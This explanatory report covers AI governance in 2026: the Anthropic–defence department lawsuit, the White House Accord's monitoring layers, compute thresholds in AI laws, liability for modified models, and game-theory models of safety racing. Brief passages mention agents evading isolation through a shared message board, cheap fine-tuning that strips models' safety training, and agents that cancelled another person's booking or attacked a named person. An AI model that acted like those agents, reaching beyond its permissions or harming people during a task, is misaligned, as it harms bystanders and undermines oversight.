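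Courts, legislatures and voters can restrain a state from within, but only if they know what it is doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, partly so that Congress could use it in writing laws. Some details of a security review should stay secret, but the public can't judge whether the government's evidence is adequate without at least seeing the framework.

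### Anthropic and the defence department

The conflict between buying AI and making it safe led to a lawsuit in 2026. Most of the facts here are undisputed and come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

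In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave separate reasons for objecting to the use of AI in domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Restricting AI to lawful uses is therefore a weak limit where the law is out of date. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He accepted that they might one day be vital for defence, but thought current models would put soldiers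 and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and said it had not accepted the offer.

According to DW, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two exclusions would have made little practical difference to the department. But Hegseth also objected on principle to any supplier having a veto. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also objects on practical grounds that commanders can't be certain what their tools will do if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

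On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would name it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

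Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and it got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, dated after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description.

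The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. It also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

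Her warning matters because training a model to refuse some tasks is an ordinary part of making it safe. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Nobody has yet shown that other developers have weakened their safeguards as a result. Anthropic, which joined the stock market in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, could afford to refuse, but a start-up that depends on one defence contract probably couldn't.

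The ban on using Claude in the department's work still stands. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

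In a television interview on 20 November, Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports the interview, also notes that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

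The department could have ended its contract and bought AI elsewhere. Lin accepted its right to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The appeals court thought a quick, complete break was reasonable because checking every system that used Claude would be slow and uncertain. That is a fair argument for removing Claude from military systems, but not for Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work. Congress should decide the underlying question of whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about its own citizens. A supplier's terms of service are a poor substitute for a law, but they may be the only limit until Congress passes one.

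### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed a promise at the White House to monitor his company's models more closely. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the administration calls AI, is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The leaders of Microsoft, Palantir and the chip company AMD attended but didn't sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, didn't sign either, although Amazon makes the best American open-weight model.

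The companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and try to ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, as will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

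The companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committee's first review by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The article lists Elon Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Michael attended the meeting 13 days after he called one of the companies present a supply chain risk.

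A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies also accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI or how capable it may become, so the Accord does little to change the value of being ahead.

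The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents from one another. An auditor testing that belief might have found the agents' message board beforehand. An audit would help much less with a decision like the release of Astra, because OpenAI already had its outside testers' warning.

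The signatories disagree with the White House about how much they have achieved. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Accord allows for later laws. But all four layers apply to companies, and none covers the AI that the government uses.

### What other governments have proposed

An American agreement can't restrain a developer in China or France, so several governments have proposed international ones. China's proposals are the oldest. Its foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in 2023 and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in 2025.

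| Proposal | Main backers | What it calls for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing with a deadline or common risk limit |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Nothing yet |
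| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | António Guterres | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing; he can't compel governments |
| China's initiatives, 2023 and 2025 | China | Human control, testing according to risk, a larger role for the UN and developing countries | Nothing; they are statements of principle |

The Paris Call comes closest to changing what developers do, because a prompt alert about one company's accident could help others avoid a similar one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but according to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call's phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when outside testing applies, as companies already could.

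Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate the Manchester Compact. In a November speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. China's 2023 initiative contains almost the same principle. Governments should be willing to sign it, since none wants to say that it plans to lose control. It would be harder for them to agree on what evidence shows that humans still have control, and on who may inspect another country's laboratories for that evidence.

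Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The reverse order may be better, because Britain could require disclosure and independent checks from developers at home now, then share its experience with other countries. Waiting makes sense mainly if a British law would push developers abroad.

Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable, but the UN can't impose a framework on its most powerful members. The United States and China can each veto a resolution in the Security Council, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. China wants the UN to have a central role, which fits its complaint that a few rich countries dominate AI. China's initiative also opposes exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which is hard to reconcile with American policy on chips.

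### Chips and copied answers

The United States has for years restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

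The American case for such controls is that powerful AI has military uses and that China shouldn't develop it with American hardware. China regards them as an attempt to hold back its development. Both can be true, since much the same rule would slow a military rival or an economic one. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres.

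A bigger lead could make it easier for American companies to be cautious. Anthropic gave up part of its lead when it held back Mythos, and a company a year ahead could do that more easily than one three months ahead. But the chip rule doesn't require anyone to use the extra time for safety. American companies also compete with one another, and restricting Moonshot doesn't reassure Anthropic about OpenAI. China also has less reason to join an agreement on pacing if it thinks the United States wants to keep it in second place.

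The second dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer might send a strong model a million questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

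Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is about its scale and the lack of permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. No public measurement shows how much distillation has contributed to narrowing the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

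Distillation weakens companies' incentive to be careful. Suppose an American company spends six months making a model safe enough to sell. A competitor can begin copying its abilities as soon as it goes on sale, and nothing obliges the competitor to copy the safeguards too. Holding a model back also prevents most competitors from copying it. A government that wants companies to take their time therefore has a good reason to help them detect mass copying, whether the customers doing it are Chinese or American.

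### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of one another might make states hold back in AI development even if no authority can compel them to. The argument starts with a state that is close to building AI far more capable than any human. That state might dominate every other state if it succeeds, or endanger them all if it loses control of the AI. Its rivals would have reason to stop it either way, so they would sabotage the project before it finished.

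If one state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to try for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the deterrent stable, it suggests that states make clear in advance what they would do, build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

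This approach is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It also needn't work every time, because even a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth billions of dollars might make a leader hesitate. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several respects.

AI progress is harder to detect and interpret than a missile launch, because it is gradual and much of it can come from better methods on computers that a company already owns. Outsiders couldn't even confirm when Anthropic had planned to start training its next model. Spies may learn more, but they can be wrong, and a government that mistakenly believed a rival was about to win might attack a harmless project.

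Sabotage may also achieve little. Nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, while a corrupted training run might set a developer back a few weeks if it keeps backups. Rivals would then have to attack repeatedly as the developer improved its defences. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but bombing a data centre inside a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A government may reasonably doubt that its rival would take that risk. It may also hide its work in response to the threat, which would make inspection harder and mistakes more likely.

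Even if the threat worked, it would deter only bids for dominance. A state that made no such bid could still deploy unreliable weapons or let its companies release untested models.

A country three months behind the leader can also copy it instead of sabotaging it, by studying its products, distilling its models or trying to steal its weights. Copying helps the country catch up if it succeeds, while sabotage only hurts the leader and risks retaliation. Sabotage becomes the better choice when a government believes the gap is about to become permanent, but by then it may have very little time to check whether that belief is right.

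## How do legal duties grow with the size of the developer?

A government can regulate every developer within its borders, but a rule that suits a company with thousands of staff could make a weekend project impractical. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have therefore written AI laws that place more duties on larger developers. They sort developers mainly by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. California and New York also use revenue.

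### Whom do the AI statutes cover?

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies AI on the European market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users, but this exemption doesn't cover supplying AI to others. The Act covers AI supplied in the course of a commercial activity even if it is free, including a model that a company gives away. A hobbyist with no business behind a project can argue that publishing it isn't commercial, but this is less clear if the project takes sponsorship.

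The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

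Developers of these models must document them for regulators and downstream developers, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights under a free licence and make no money from the model. A team loses the exemption even if it charges only commercial users, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

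The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and releasing such a model openly doesn't exempt its developer from any duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue to the Commission that its model is less capable than would be expected from that amount of computation. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

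California's SB 53 starts higher, at 10^26 operations, and divides the developers above that line by revenue. All of them must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large companies, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its report breaks the law but doesn't risk a civil penalty. The penalty may also matter little to the large companies, since Anthropic spends $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every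 13 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for their supervision.

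Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a requirement for yearly independent audits, and coverage of models distilled from frontier models. The amended law mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Neither state can stop a release under these laws merely because a model is too dangerous.

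China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, use neither threshold and apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. All providers are responsible for keeping illegal content out of their services' answers. A five-person start-up with a public chatbot can therefore have substantial duties in China but none under California's SB 53.

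### Delays in Europe, and a possible override in America

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover (Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026)). The amendments also simplified paperwork for smaller firms. They didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

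No federal statute in the United States overrides the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge them in court, but the privacy group EPIC contends that an order can't repeal a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, it would have required independent audits every six months for companies above the same $500 million line (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).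 Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves that version's chances.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to firms that use an enormous amount of computing power, so the cost to small firms is a poor argument against them. Supporters of a single national rule often point to small firms. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that conflicting state requirements cost small firms the most. That may be true of state laws on age verification, his example.

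### How far away is a hobbyist from the thresholds?

Suppose a hobbyist owns one good AI chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips are idle much of the time while data loads, so assume it averages 40% of that rate. Over a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, the chip performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 31.5 million operations, or about 1.3 × 10^22. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold, and what the same computation would cost to rent at an assumed $3 per chip per hour.

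| Threshold | Where it applies | Time on one chip | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose model | 8 years | $210,000 |
| 10^25 | EU, presumed systemic risk | 800 years | $21 million |
| 10^26 | California, and New York from January | 8,000 years | $210 million |

Most hobby projects are much smaller than this. Running a server with eight such chips for three hours costs about $73 at that price and performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations. Even the lowest threshold is nearly 3,000 times higher.

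A start-up, by contrast, could come under the EU's strictest model rules with a single ambitious training run. Arcee, the company of 30 people, spent about $20 million on training its large model, which at these prices would almost pay for 10^25 operations. That is the EU's threshold, and California's is ten times higher.

### One model, four developers

Most hobbyists and start-ups modify existing models instead of training their own from scratch. In the EU, a developer who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

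A programmer might fine-tune an open-weight model to find security weaknesses in websites. Suppose the model has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and its original training took 10^24 operations. Going through 1,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each three times amounts to about 3 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning needs 6 × 30 billion × 3 million, or about 5.4 × 10^17 operations. The chip in the previous example could do that in 23 minutes. The EU's threshold for this model is 3.3 × 10^23 operations, about 600,000 times higher.

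The programmer might keep the model for private use or publish it for free. A start-up might sell a website-testing service that uses it. A frontier company might build the same ability into its own leading model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Their duties would differ as follows.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January | General law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, private use | None for personal, non-professional use | None | Don't test other people's sites without permission; pay for damage caused by carelessness |
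| The same person, publishing free | None for the weights alone; transparency duties can apply to a finished chatbot | None | The same, with possible liability for knowingly supplying a hacking tool |
| Start-up selling it | Tell users they are dealing with AI; mark generated content; train staff | None | The same, plus product liability and its contracts with customers |
| Frontier company | All the start-up's duties, plus documentation, copyright policy, data summary, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents, summaries of internal risks; registration in New York | The same as the start-up |

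The frontier company has many more legal duties because it used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model. None of the extra duties depends on the model's ability to attack websites. If the company trained and sold only the smaller model, California would not require a safety report on it, and the EU would normally impose only the basic duties for general-purpose models.

The start-up's position would be less certain if it had modified a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the original developer's computing power doesn't count towards the start-up's total. But the law's definition of a frontier model includes the computing power used in the original training, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune such models to check whether they are covered.

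Under the EU rule, a start-up could become a legal provider because the original developer keeps its training computation secret. If the downstream developer can't estimate that figure, it must use a threshold of a third of 10^23 instead, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For the 30-billion-parameter model, that would lower the threshold tenfold, to about $70,000 worth of computing. The new provider of an ordinary model only has to document its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full set of duties, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

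### Does computing power measure danger?

Computing power is a useful legal test because developers can estimate it before training begins, and most hobbyists can quickly tell that they are far below the limit. If the law applied only to dangerous models, every developer would have to test for dangerous abilities to find out whether it covered them. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable starting point for now.

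Training compute is closer to a measure of cost than of danger. A model that took 10^24 operations to train and can only play chess is expensive and harmless, and the Commission's guidelines exclude it. Cheap and dangerous models are a harder problem. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised models' safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that another team undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Both modifications used far less than a third of the original training compute, so neither would make anyone a provider in the EU.

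Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge, so the original developer can test the model without its safeguards before release to see whether someone could make it harmful by spending $200 to remove them. Developers must assess such risks for models above 10^25, but nobody has to test models below that threshold for dangerous abilities, and fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. Better training methods also let developers achieve more with the same computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the capable models.

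California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The Commission can act faster by designating a model below the threshold, provided it notices the model in time.

The EU has also shown that a law can target danger directly. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, a provider breaks the ban if that is the system's purpose, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such results and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban has no compute threshold, and the Act's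 open-source exemption doesn't cover banned systems. It works because the forbidden result is easy to recognise. A similar ban on models that find security weaknesses would also harm the honest testers who need them.

### Who should answer for a modified model?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a choice between regulating the people who modify models, making the original developers guard against harmful modifications, and relying on guidance and existing law.

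Regulating downstream developers directly would put the duty on whoever created the added risk. These developers might have to test modified models for dangerous new abilities or report incidents. But they often know too little about the original model to test a modified version properly. Compliance could also take far longer than the modification itself. The programmer who spent 23 minutes training the website-testing model could need several weeks to comply. Regulators would also have to find the developers before they could enforce the rules, and there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations.

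Original developers are fewer and richer than the people who modify their models, and they know the models better. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can screen customers' training data and close accounts. But it can't foresee every modification, and if it is liable for all of them, it may forbid useful ones. It also loses this control over fine-tuning once it publishes the weights, so holding original developers responsible works least well for the models that hobbyists use most.

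Guidance and clearer liability law would burden small developers least, but may not be enough. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, extending the rules for original developers to cover downstream risks, and adding narrow duties for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order seems right. The narrow duties could depend on what someone has changed, so that they apply to a person who publishes a powerful model with its safeguards removed, but not to someone who fine-tunes the same model to summarise recipes.

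Toh and Jain would regulate access instead. They propose three tiers: open models of limited ability for learning, stronger models for research and development, and frontier systems that only vetted organisations can use, with every use recorded. An independent body would assess each system's abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. Computing power would count only as a rough first indicator.

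This would cover some systems that fall below compute thresholds. If the website-testing model ran for long periods with authority to act on outside systems, its autonomy would push it towards the top tier, however little its training cost. But the programmer could add that autonomy at home, after downloading the model from a lower tier. The tiers would also do little about strong open models that people already have, and users of restricted models would have to give up their anonymity. The tiers would be most useful for deciding who gets the next dangerous capability first, before anyone publishes it. Toh and Jain don't claim that tiers would eliminate misuse.

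### When only general law applies

Developers below every threshold still have to obey the laws that apply to everyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act state that their duties add to other legal duties. The White House also wants to keep general laws, although its March proposal would stop states from penalising AI developers for what other people do unlawfully with their products (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). This protection would be fair for a developer who published an ordinary coding model, but much too generous for one who knew that most of their users were criminals.

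Negligence law makes people pay for damage that they should have foreseen and could have prevented with reasonable care. It covers developers of any size, so a court could apply it to a hobbyist who released an agent onto other people's computers and forgot about it. The victim has to prove that the developer was careless, that the carelessness caused the damage, and that the loss is one the court recognises. The person whom the OpenClaw agent removed from the gym's waiting list was wronged, but would probably find it hard to get compensation.

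Product liability is stricter, because the victim must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. The EU's revised directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the start-up in the example, whatever its size, but normally not the hobbyist, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

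Computer misuse law makes it a crime to enter or damage a system without permission. Britain also makes it a crime to supply a tool believing that someone will probably use it for such an offence. This could apply to someone who wrote a program like ARTEX, but prosecutors would have to prove what that person believed, and honest security testers publish similar tools. Intent is also a problem when an agent breaks in by itself. The gym member, for example, may never have imagined that the agent would cancel someone else's booking.

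All three depend on finding the person responsible. Scott Shambaugh, for example, couldn't have sued the operator of the agent that attacked him without first finding out who the operator was. If the person lives abroad, the victim may also need a foreign court or police force to cooperate.

The other difficulty is that very few individuals could pay large damages. If a court awarded just $100 to each of the roughly 67,000 people whose data was stolen with ARTEX, the total would be $6.7 million. Prison can deter people who can't pay, but only if they expect the police to catch them. Gomes similarly concludes that liability gives commercial developers an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse.

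Governments could put more responsibility on the platforms that host models and code, since these have known addresses and enough money to pay damages. A platform that had to pay for any harmful upload would probably delete many harmless projects as a precaution. A narrower duty to act quickly once someone reports a dangerous model would avoid most of these deletions.

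## Does competition lead developers to cut safety? What the formal models show

The AI statutes don't limit how fast the largest companies move, so it matters a lot whether competition pushes them to cut safety. Researchers can't rerun the AI race without rivals and compare the results, so they study it with formal models. These models simplify the race and assume that each developer does whatever serves it best, given what the others do. In most of the models, the likely outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

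In most of the models, competition makes AI more dangerous. The models differ in how large this effect is and in whether the developers could stop it themselves.

### Only the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

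A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader would like to be very safe, but then the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk. To do so, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. It would then win, and would avoid disaster with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up therefore holds back only if:

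(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D* / *e*

The leader can choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, and can be completely safe if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The runner-up could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because losing already gives it an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

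To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range. The table gives the results of their formulas for a range twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
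| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, mainly because the leader's margin over the runner-up tends to shrink. Knowing the teams' positions also adds to the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to cut safety, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether doing so would win the race.

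Adding teams can also lower the risk. Going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3% to 0.5% when the range of capabilities is ten times as wide as the gain from dropping all precautions, *e* is 1 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Developers could lower *e*, and so make the race safer, by making losing less bad. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose *e* is 1, the winner gives away half, and every company values donated money 60% as much as money it keeps. Winning is then worth 0.8 and losing 0.3, which has the same effect as lowering *e* to 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, the risk falls from 70% to 52%.

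Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from such a promise, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. The promise could take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no one benefits without joining. Making the winner pay would be harder, because a company that had just built the most powerful AI in the world might be able to obstruct the courts.

### What if luck decides the race?

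In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the top score always wins, but research is rarely that predictable. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a race between two states. In their model, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises a state's chance of winning. In an indecisive race, a state that cuts safety would probably still need luck to win, so it has less reason to cut.

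Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building one would take. The United States then spent heavily to build a bomb quickly. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this was improbable, but he and his colleagues worried until the test was over.

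Luck also affects whether two states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. They may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. When the states are hostile and luck plays little part in who wins, the second effect is stronger, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, this happens once a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning.

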